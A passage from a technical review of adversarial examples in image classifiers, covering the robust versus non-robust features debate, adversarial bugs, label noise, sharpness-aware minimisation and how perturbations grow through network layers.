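Goh measured the leakage with ten linear features from a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Because the features are linear, he could prove that they were robust at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25. A linear model that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images after training on the random-target set, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. Robust features therefore explain part of the random-target result, and 23.5% is a lower bound because robust features from a deep network might explain more. The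 total accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, not the 88% that Goh used for comparison, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The fixed-target set showed no leakage, so its lower accuracy is the stronger evidence for the theory.

Goh also found a flaw in the definitions. Goh's example adds a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.6 to an unrelated, useless feature that an attacker can change by 10, then divides the sum by √2 to keep the variance at 1. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.42, and an attack can lower that by about 7. The definition therefore counts it as a useful, non-robust feature, even though everything predictive in it is robust. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition allows such mixtures but argued that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as the main explanation. An attack on a mixture would change only its useless part. The new network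 would then connect the predictive part with the wrong class and score badly on clean images.

Goh compared trucks with frogs along CIFAR-10's principal components and found no single direction that was both useful and non-robust. The least robust directions were also among the least useful. Adding up many of these weak directions, with signs chosen to match the labels, did give a feature with both properties. This resembles the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

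### Usefulness outside supervised learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether a pattern should count as a useful feature if it helps only one kind of training. They pointed to backdoors, meaningless marks that an attacker puts into training images to control a classifier's answer. A classifier can learn such a mark even though it has nothing to do with what the images show.

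They therefore trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion modelling. They then kept each network's representation fixed, trained a linear classifier on it with labels, and tested the result on clean images. They divided its accuracy by that of the same method trained on the original photographs, and called the ratio relative usefulness.

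On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored at least 0.791 with every method, including ordinary supervised training. The non-robust set scored 0.307 with its worst method and 0.433 with contrastive learning. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust set scored 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with a diffusion model.

The reverse experiment gave a similar result. Li, Wang and colleagues built non-robust images by starting from random noise and attacking a contrastive network. Contrastive training on these images gave 60.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while supervised training on them gave 18.7%. Each training method seems to use its own faint patterns, which help the other methods little.

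Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture stayed the same. In one test, a classifier built on a contrastive network had 78.5% accuracy on clean images. An attack on the contrastive objective reduced this only to 70.3%, while a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. However, a simplified attack that moved the image's representation as far as possible from its original position reduced accuracy to 33.2%, so the separation is not absolute.

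These results support a more limited account of transfer, since networks trained on the same photographs do not all develop the same weaknesses. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the patterns predict labels. Training without labels does little to make a network preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. Most of the visible content of a non-robust training image comes from a random starting picture, and a network that learns to represent that picture gives the linear classifier little information for predicting the label. Non-robust features also differ from backdoors in one respect, because a backdoor has no effect until an attacker inserts it into a picture, while a network that has learned non-robust features does well on unaltered photographs. It is therefore fair to describe these features as useful for supervised classification, which is all that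 the definition of Ilyas and colleagues requires.

### Why the robust set gives so little robustness

The robust set is the weakest part of the original evidence. If it contained only robust features, a network trained on it should resist attack about as well as the adversarially trained network used to build it. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the network trained on the robust set had 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 70.9% for the adversarially trained network.

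They traced part of the loss to the change from altered to ordinary images. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise, the network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 was 77.3% on its own training images, 62.5% on new images altered in the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. The drop was about 15 percentage points from training images to new altered images, and another 14 from those to ordinary images.

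Larger budgets and stronger attacks reduce the benefit further. Using AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, Li, Wang and colleagues measured 12.4% robust accuracy for a supervised network trained on a robust set. Without data augmentation, the random flips and shifts applied to each training image, robust accuracy was only 4.3%. They concluded that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data.

Crawford and colleagues compared the networks at several ℓ∞ budgets, using 100 steps of PGD.

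| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust at 3/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary training on the robust set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At 3/255, the robust set is a clear improvement on the original images. At the usual budget of 8/255, it makes almost no difference.

One possible reason is that the robust set removes non-robust features but leaves a network open to flaws specific to its own weights. Crawford and colleagues expected this, but by their measure of feature use, most successful attacks at 8/255 changed features shared by separately trained networks. They proposed instead that non-robust features re-emerge during training.

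To check this, they repeated the construction with the network trained in the ordinary way on the robust set. They altered random pictures until the activations these produced in the network matched its activations for other images. If the network used robust features, the altered pictures should have come to resemble those other images. But the altered pictures mostly still looked like the ones they started from, as happens with an ordinary network.

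Crawford and colleagues explain the re-emergence by noting that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network uses. Other research suggests that robust features are made up of many useful, non-robust ones. A picture with a visible dog's ear also contains faint patterns that go with dog's ears, and a network trained in the ordinary way can learn those patterns instead of the ear. The evidence from the second construction is a visual comparison of sample images, so it is suggestive rather than exact, but it is consistent with the steep fall in robust accuracy between 3/255 and 8/255.

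This weakens Engstrom and colleagues' argument that the robust set is a counterexample to the view that standard training methods lead to vulnerability whatever the data. The set does show that changing the data can change robustness. But nobody has yet used it to produce a network that withstands attacks within the usual budget without adversarial training, and non-robust features tend to return, which suggests that the training method favours them.

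### Why gradient descent might prefer non-robust solutions

Many settings of a large network's weights fit the same training images. The implicit bias of a training method is its tendency to arrive at some of these settings rather than others. Several theorems show that this bias can lead to a non-robust network even when a robust one exists for the same data.

The proof mentioned earlier, from *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi and colleagues, 2022), is one of these, but it covers only attacks on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples. Its data consists of k clusters of points in d dimensions. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and all the points in a cluster share a label of 1 or −1. The clusters are far apart, so robust classification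 is possible.

Frei and colleagues built a robust network by hand, with one hidden unit for each cluster. The unit for cluster j computes

max(0, 4μ_j·x/d − 2)

This is about 2 for a point in cluster j and 0 for a point in any other cluster. Only one unit is active near a typical point, so the output changes slowly, and an attacker needs a perturbation longer than √d/8 to reverse the answer.

A simpler classifier adds up all the centres, each multiplied by its label y_j:

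w·x, where w = (1/d) · Σ y_j μ_j

At the centre of a cluster, the score is close to the correct label of 1 or −1. But the score depends on movement along all k centres at once, and w has length √(k/d), so the boundary is only about √(d/k) away. With 3,072 dimensions and 100 clusters, the centres are 55 from the origin and 78 from each other, but only 5.5 from the boundary.

Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps leads to networks with the same weakness as the sum, if it first fits the training data. The trained network classifies nearly all new points correctly, but a perturbation along w, with a length of order √(d/k), reverses nearly all of its answers. Apart from its sign, the same perturbation works for every point and for every network that the training could reach, so the theorem implies transfer. Widening the network doesn't help, so having enough parameters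 for a smooth solution, as the law of robustness requires, doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

The proof relies on an earlier finding that this kind of training tends towards solutions that reach a given margin with small weights. Suppose each class has k/2 clusters, and define a network's weight size as half the sum of its squared weights. The averaged solution uses two hidden units, one for the sum of each class's centres, and can give every centre a margin of 1 with a weight size of √(2k/d). Using one unit per cluster requires a weight size of at least k/√d, even without the thresholds that make the network robust. With 100 clusters, that is about seven times as large.

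Ilyas and colleagues would call w·x a useful, non-robust feature, but the same data also contains robust features that predict the label just as well. So the non-robust features in the data are only part of the explanation. The other part is that training produces a classifier that relies on them rather than on the robust ones.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed the weights through training and proved what they become. In their version of the problem, the centres are exactly at right angles and the initial weights are very small. After a limited number of steps, the weights of every hidden unit point almost exactly along the average of the cluster centres for one class, which confirms a conjecture by Min and Vidal in this setting. The network behaves like

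|J₊| · max(0, μ₊·x) − |J₋| · max(0, μ₋·x)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the centres in the two classes, and |J₊| and |J₋| are the numbers of clusters in each.

They also proved that more detailed labels can remove the problem. If training uses a separate label for each cluster, each hidden unit learns a single centre. Summing the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. A non-robust network can also fit the detailed labels, but with these labels the implicit bias of gradient descent favours the robust solution.

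The proof's conditions are far from practice, because the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which for ten clusters is ten billion if we ignore the constant. However, the hidden units still learned averages in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Li, Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the final layers of a CIFAR-10 network. When they merged the ten classes into two groups of five, each hidden unit's weights matched all five classes in its group about equally. With the usual ten labels, each unit's weights mostly matched one class.

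They also trained whole networks with either ten labels or two, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, where the two groups were odd and even digits. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust on the two-group task.

The theorems show that training can favour a non-robust solution, but averaging over clusters does not produce perturbations as small as those that fool real networks. With k clusters, the perturbation is about 1/√k of the input's length. The conditions of Frei and colleagues keep k below d/10, or about 307 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, so the perturbation is still nearly 6% of the input's length. The attacks of Shamir and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network needed about 1%.

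Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also train with all ten labels but have almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. If averaging is a major cause of their vulnerability, the averaging must occur among features within a class, such as the ears, fur and outline of a cat. Li, Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition substantially more robust, as this version of the explanation would predict.

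## Adversarial examples that contain no useful features

Ilyas and colleagues used PGD in their retraining experiments without restricting which perturbations it could find. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool a network almost as reliably, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing that helps it classify clean ones. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs because they exploit a flaw in one trained network rather than a predictive pattern in the data.

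### An attack that fools only one network

A targeted PGD attack follows the gradient towards the wrong class, and this gradient can add real evidence for that class. Photographs of planes often have a blue background, for example, so an attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer. To keep such evidence out, Nakkiran added a second term to the loss that the attacker minimises:

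L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

Here f is the attacked network, t is the target class, y is the correct label, and the f_i are other networks trained for the same task. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other networks' answers correct. Making the picture bluer would lower the first term, but it would raise the second if the other networks have also learned to associate blue with planes.

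Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. The ensemble was ten more ResNet-18s with different random starting weights. To measure transfer, Nakkiran counted how often another trained ResNet-18, not used in the attack, chose the target class. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. The last two columns give the retrained network's accuracy on clean images, measured first against the true labels and then against labels shifted by one class.

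| Attack | Success | Transfer | Retrained, true labels | Retrained, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's loss, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's loss, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

After training on Nakkiran's images, the network scored below the 10% expected from random guessing because it had learned the wrong labels for most visible objects. The perturbations might still have contained useful patterns that the network didn't learn because it relied on the objects instead. Crawford and colleagues tested this possibility by choosing target classes at random, so that the objects did not help predict the labels. Training on images made with Nakkiran's loss then gave 11.3% accuracy on clean images, barely better than guessing, compared with 62.0% for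 ordinary PGD images.

Even this result depends somewhat on the choice of network. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) trained two architectures on the same relabelled CIFAR-10 images. A VGG-16 reached 71.0% accuracy on clean images, but a ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%. The useful patterns were present, but the ResNet-18 failed to learn them in a form that worked on clean images.

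### A fragile network for black and white images

Nakkiran also designed a task for which a fully robust rule exists but ordinary training produces a fragile network. The images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 and are either all black (−1) or all white (1). Each pixel value has random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that uses the average brightness gets the colour right even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

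Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel, about one level on the usual 256-level scale, was then enough to flip its prediction for almost every test image.

Both label noise and pixel noise are necessary. Without wrong labels, the network has nothing to learn except the colour. Pixel noise makes each image unique, so the network can memorise which ones have wrong labels. Otherwise all the white images would be identical, and no function can give identical inputs different labels. To memorise the wrong labels, the network must give different answers to two white images that differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel, which requires a steep function. Stopping after one pass through the training data gave a robust network. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that networks stay robust on this task when there is no label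 noise or overfitting.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting wrong labels can make any classifier vulnerable. Suppose most of the data falls into a limited number of small clusters, each belonging to one class. With enough training examples, every cluster will contain at least one mislabeled example. A classifier that fits all the labels misclassifies that example, and an attacker can turn any other image in the cluster into it with a small change.

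They also trained a network on noisy copies of one MNIST 0 and one MNIST 1, with some labels flipped. In the network's last hidden layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. Sanyal and colleagues also found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, and adversarially trained networks did not fit those images.

The theorem does not explain how strongly label noise affects real networks. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters, but their version needs far more data. They roughly estimate that a guarantee for MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 would require a number of training images hundreds of digits long, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also proved that no guarantee covering all classifiers and all data can be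 much better, because some classifiers can fit each wrong label with little effect on the surrounding region. In real networks, the errors apparently spread further, which they attribute to the implicit bias of the network and its training.

Label noise also only partly explains adversarial vulnerability in photographs. Sanyal and colleagues found that removing it does not make a network robust, and Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling mistakes do less harm than random mistakes at the same rate.

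### The dispute over the definition

Nakkiran declined to use Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature for the black and white images, because under it every dataset has non-robust features. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In the black and white task, for example, one such function returns the correct colour when every pixel is within 0.1 of pure black or pure white, and the opposite colour otherwise. The function is perfectly useful because all the images meet this condition, but an attacker can reverse its output by pushing a single pixel just outside the range. It is therefore a useful, non-robust feature under the definition, even though the weakness comes entirely from the function's output on inputs that never occur. Nakkiran wanted a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, but knew of no satisfactory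 one.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs, but argued that some of the vulnerability will remain even if researchers remove every bug. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks and that a new network learns nothing useful from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. They didn't directly answer the objection to the definition. In reply to Goh's related criticism, they had said that their framework was meant to describe and predict their experimental results, and that they left a more precise one to future research.

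Another part of their reply is weaker. They argued that if PGD added only small traces of useful features, a network trained on the fixed-target set would rely mainly on the visible objects, but their own network relied mainly on the perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks, the network relied more on the objects, with 40.4% accuracy on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the true ones. The preference for non-robust features therefore depends on the attack and the network, although 23.7% is still well above guessing.

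### Measuring how much an attack uses shared features

Since both kinds of adversarial example exist, Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each is among those that ordinary PGD finds. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture, data and method but different random seeds, and averaged the four networks' output probabilities. This average should change if the attack alters a predictive pattern in the image, but stay nearly the same if it exploits a flaw of the attacked network alone.

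They score an attack that turns an image x with label y into x′ with the wrong label y′ as

JSΔ = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / ρ(y, y′)

where F is the average output of the four networks. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical lists of probabilities and grows as they differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between F's outputs for two clean images, one from each class. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' output as much as replacing a cat with a dog would. A score near 0 marks a bug.

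To validate the score, Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Their networks had trained with the same alterations, so a prediction that depends on features learned from the data should survive them. With ordinary PGD at ℓ∞ 16/255, the attacked network still chose the target class for 95.1% of the altered images. With Nakkiran's loss, it chose the target class for only 3.9% and returned to the correct class for 85.7%.

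This supports the score at its extremes, since Nakkiran's loss is designed to keep the other networks' predictions unchanged. It doesn't show how to separate bugs from features for ordinary attacks, and Crawford and colleagues think the two probably form a continuum.

### Bugs at small and large budgets

The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below a threshold. It covers one network trained normally and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method designed to improve accuracy on clean images.

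| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary: robust accuracy | Ordinary: below 0.01 | Ordinary: below 0.10 | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

For the ordinary network, most successful attacks at 1/255 score below 0.10, but almost none do at 8/255. Many attacks fail at 1/255, the smallest budget, so low-scoring attacks make up only about a fifth of all test images there. That share rises to more than a third at 3/255, then falls to almost zero at 8/255.

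The bugs do not disappear at larger budgets. Any perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at 8/255 with almost no transfer. The table shows only the weaknesses that PGD exploits. PGD keeps raising the loss after the first error, and Crawford and colleagues argue that predictive features strongly influence the gradients it follows, because those features shape the loss during training. Waseda and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their tests, attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation hardly transferred, even to a copy of the attacked network saved 20 passes before the end of training.

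With adversarial training, the change occurs at larger budgets. At 8/255, 36.6% of successful attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.10, and the share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. Bugs may therefore cause a substantial part of the errors that robust networks still make at the usual budget. On SVHN, the share at 8/255 was only 9.4%, so it depends on the dataset.

### Sharpness and adversarial bugs

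SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even when the weights themselves change slightly:

min over w of Σ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(w + v; x, y)

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) has the same form as adversarial training, except that it perturbs the model's weights instead of the image. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% at a small ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Clean accuracy also rose, from 76.0% to 78.7%, whereas adversarial training reduced it to 64.2% or less.

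Zhang and colleagues concluded that SAM teaches a network more robust features. To support this, they proved that in a simple linear model with one robust feature and many non-robust ones, SAM increases the relative weight on the robust feature by a fraction of about 2r²/3 when r is small. For r = 0.1, the increase is less than 1%. The model also assumes the best classifier for the whole distribution, so there are no accidents of training for SAM to remove.

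Crawford and colleagues think that SAM mainly removes bugs. They plotted the loss for the target class around attacked images and found that bugs lie in narrow pits, while attacks that use shared features lie in regions as flat as those around clean images. SAM reduced the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255, and from 34.7% to 0.2% on SVHN at 3/255.

A test of whether the features had also become more robust measured the smallest perturbation that fools a network when the attack takes its gradients only from the four other networks. This attack must use patterns that those networks share. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation was 0.38 for both ordinary training and SAM, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. On SVHN, it was 0.65 for ordinary training, 0.59 for SAM and 1.03 for adversarial training. SAM therefore seems to leave the features as fragile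 as before, which would explain why it helps only against small perturbations and does not reduce clean accuracy.

### Does disagreement between networks mark a bug?

The score assumes that networks with different random seeds learn the same predictive features. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives evidence that they share only some of them. Averaging the outputs of ten 34-layer networks that differed only in their seeds raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.65% to 94.97%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. Training the ten as one combined network brought no gain, so the benefit does not come from size alone. They argue that a picture often contains several clues that are each enough to identify the object. A network can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, and its random starting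 weights influence which of these it learns.

An attack on a feature that only the attacked network has learned would look like a bug, even though the feature predicts the class. If one network in ten learns a particular feature, there is a 66% chance that none of the four comparison networks has learned it. A larger ensemble would make this mistake less likely.

Waseda and colleagues found differences even between two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights and training images. They perturbed images to push the two networks towards different wrong classes, then trained new networks on these images, labelled with the wrong classes for one network or the other. The new networks classified clean images with 50.1% accuracy using one set of labels and 59.2% using the other. The perturbations therefore contained useful patterns for both classes, and the two original networks weighted them differently.

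The score can also miss changes to features that all the networks share, because probabilities barely change when a network is very confident. Suppose an attack on a two-class ensemble cuts its margin from 8 to 4. The probability of the correct class falls only from 99.97% to 98.2%. If clean images of the two classes get nearly opposite outputs, the score is about 0.09, so the attack would count as a bug at the 0.10 threshold despite halving the margin. This problem is most likely at small budgets, where the reported share of bugs is highest. Comparing logits instead of probabilities would reduce it.

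Agreement between networks does not prove that an attack uses a predictive feature either. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that networks trained on similar data can develop the same internal flaws, in which case an attack could transfer without using a useful pattern. The number of attacks counted as bugs also depends on the comparison networks. It would probably be higher with an ensemble trained without labels, given the poor transfer between training methods that Li, Wang and colleagues found.

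Crawford and colleagues accept that their assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, especially where accuracy varies widely between training runs. They suggest resistance to random alterations as another measure, which needs no other networks but depends on the strength of the alterations used in training. A more direct test of the score would be to train a new network on the low-scoring examples that ordinary PGD finds at 1/255, with random target labels. If those examples are bugs, the network should do no better than guessing on clean images.

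## How a perturbation changes the intermediate activations

An attack works through the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next, whether it exploits a predictive pattern or a flaw of one network. Researchers follow a perturbation through the layers to see where its effect becomes large. They also retrain or replace parts of the network to find which parts the error depends on.

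### Measuring the change at each layer

The basic measurement is the distance between the activations of a clean image and those of its attacked version. Raw distances are hard to compare across layers, because some layers have more values than others, or larger ones. Engstrom and colleagues therefore divided by the usual distance between images in their reply to the *Distill* comments. If f(x) is the list of activations at one layer, their ratio is

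R(f) = E[ max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ] / E[ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ]

The numerator is the largest change an attacker can cause at that layer within the budget, averaged over images. The denominator is the average distance between the activations of two random images. A ratio of 0.1 means an attack can move the activations a tenth as far, on average, as replacing the image with a different one.

This ratio allows a separate attack on each layer. To follow one attack through the network, we can use the same attacked image at every layer and use random noise of the same size as a control. The figures below are invented.

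| Stage | Change under attack | Usual distance between images | Ratio, attack | Ratio, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Layer 1 | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Layer 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Logits | 12 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.03 |

The ratio grows 24-fold under attack, although no single step multiplies it by more than 2.5. This is the growth that one attack achieves, whereas the product of layer norms assumes the worst case at every layer. The raw change falls from 20 to 12 at the last step while the ratio more than doubles, so the raw change would be misleading here. The noise starts at the same ratio but shrinks, so this network magnifies the attack's direction rather than small changes in general.

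Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, compared how adversarial perturbations and random noise change the activations of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They divided the change at each layer by the size of the clean activations and averaged the result over 30 attacked images. The change from adversarial perturbations grew from layer to layer and ended far larger than the change from random noise.

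Liao and colleagues first tried to clean attacked images with a denoising network trained to restore the pixels. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the denoiser cut the average pixel distance from the original image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14%. The remaining perturbation grew through the classifier's layers until it was almost as large as the original attack's effect. They then trained the denoiser to restore the logits instead, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. Its output was further from the original in pixels than the attacked images were, but the change at the top layer was close to that caused by random noise. The attacks were made without knowledge of the denoiser, so the 69.2% figure does not establish robustness. The results do show that the size of a change in the pixels is a poor guide to its size in the last layers.

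### Where the change becomes large

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how much the change in activations grew between consecutive stages of four architectures on three datasets. They defined the growth factor at each step as the mean squared change per activation at one stage divided by that at the stage before. They also applied random crops, horizontal flips and random noise to clean images, and set a limit for each step at three standard deviations above the average growth. At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of all the factors.

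The place of the largest growth varied with the dataset and the architecture.

| Dataset | Networks | Most common place of largest growth | Attacked images over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 and -34, VGG-11 and -13 | Last hidden layer to logits | 90–98% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 and -34 | Third to fourth block | 83–84% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 and -13 | Fourth to fifth block | 82–84% |
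| ImageNet | ResNet-18 and -34 | Third to fourth block | 85–86% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 and -13 | Pixels to first block | 82–84% |

Some of this variation may come from how the change was measured. Yun and colleagues divided the change in activations by the number of activations but not by the usual distance between images, so a layer that enlarges everything shows large growth for any change. Crops and flips also alter the pixels far more than an attack does, so random noise is the fairer control.

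A large increase in the perturbation near the output is weak evidence that the last layers cause the vulnerability. A successful attack has to change the logits about as much as a change of class would, so the increase may only reflect the wrong prediction. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019), the normalised distance between clean and adversarial activations stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped in the final fully connected layer, but the direction of the activations had already begun to change in the convolutional layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports a more gradual change in a vision transformer, with little effect in layers 0 to 2 and growing divergence in layers 3 to 8.

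Which layers fail also depends on which layer the attacker targets. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a 152-layer ResNet with a linear classifier trained on each intermediate layer. An attack on the final output raised the probability of the target class only in the very last layers, while attacks on the early or middle classifiers mainly fooled layers at the same depth. So the network has weaknesses at every depth, and an ordinary attack reveals only those that affect the output. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports 46.1% accuracy under attack when a standard ResNet-18's middle layers are used for classification, compared with 4.9% at its output, but the higher figure is evidence of robustness only if the attacker targets the middle layers too.

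An attack also doesn't need to leave a conspicuous trace. Yun and colleagues built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers, then attacked the classifier and the detector together with perturbations of up to 8/255. When the detector was set to flag 5% of clean images, 77% to 79% of these attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

### Each layer's share of the error

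Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, tried to measure how much each layer contributes to the error. For every layer of an MNIST classifier, they trained a generator that turns the layer's activations into a realistic digit while keeping the information that decides the class. They attacked a test image, generated a digit from its activations at one layer, and gave that digit to the classifier. If the classifier still recognises the original digit, the attack has not yet caused the error at that layer. A layer's contribution is the drop in accuracy from the previous layer to that one.

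The attack was PGD with 40 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Layer | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: fall | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| Convolution 2 | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| Convolution 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
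| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

In both networks, the first layer accounts for nearly half of the total fall. The generated digits also changed shape gradually, with an attacked 0 turning into a 6. In a classifier that labels faces as male or female, pictures from the early layers showed altered eyes and noses, and those from the deeper layers showed altered hair and backgrounds.

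These figures depend on the generators, which are themselves neural networks. The generator for the first layer passes the activations through three more convolutional layers, and the perturbation may cause errors in those too. Some of the 47.4 points could therefore be due to the generator rather than the classifier's first layer.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the cause more directly by changing the architecture. The second and fourth convolutional layers include max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group of four. A small perturbation can change which value is largest, and the attack did this at 40.9% of positions in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. They replaced max-pooling with averaging and repeated the adversarial training. Accuracy under a 100-step attack rose from 82.0% to 87.5% on MNIST. It rose by only 0.9 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, so max-pooling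 is a small part of the problem on photographs.

### Retraining selected blocks

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) tested which layers have to change for a network to become robust. They divided ResNet and VGG networks into six blocks and trained each network normally. They then reset some blocks to random weights and trained them adversarially while keeping the rest frozen. They also did the reverse, starting from an adversarially trained network and retraining some of its blocks on clean images.

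On CIFAR-10, adversarial training of the early blocks made a network robust, while adversarial training of the late blocks alone did not. Retraining just the first two blocks of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness and hardly affected clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the test one layer at a time on a ResNet-18. The first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh. They also tried every combination of blocks in that network, and no combination without the early blocks made it robust.

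It makes sense that retraining the late blocks fails, because later layers can use only the activations they receive. If an attacker can make the frozen early layers produce nearly the same activations for a cat and a dog, no later layer can distinguish them.

The success of retraining the early layers is harder to interpret. Early layers that remove a perturbation protect the later layers, however sensitive those remain. A denoiser placed in front of an unchanged network works the same way. The experiment therefore shows that retraining the early layers is an effective repair, but the vulnerability may originate elsewhere in the network.

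Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness, but their ImageNet results are less clear-cut because the middle blocks of a ResNet-50 also mattered. Engstrom and colleagues' measurements are another reason for caution. By their ratio, the first few layers of ordinary VGG and AlexNet networks were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, yet the final answers of VGG and AlexNet were not much more robust than an ordinary ResNet's. The ratio measures only how far activations move, and a short move in a direction that later layers magnify can still change the answer.

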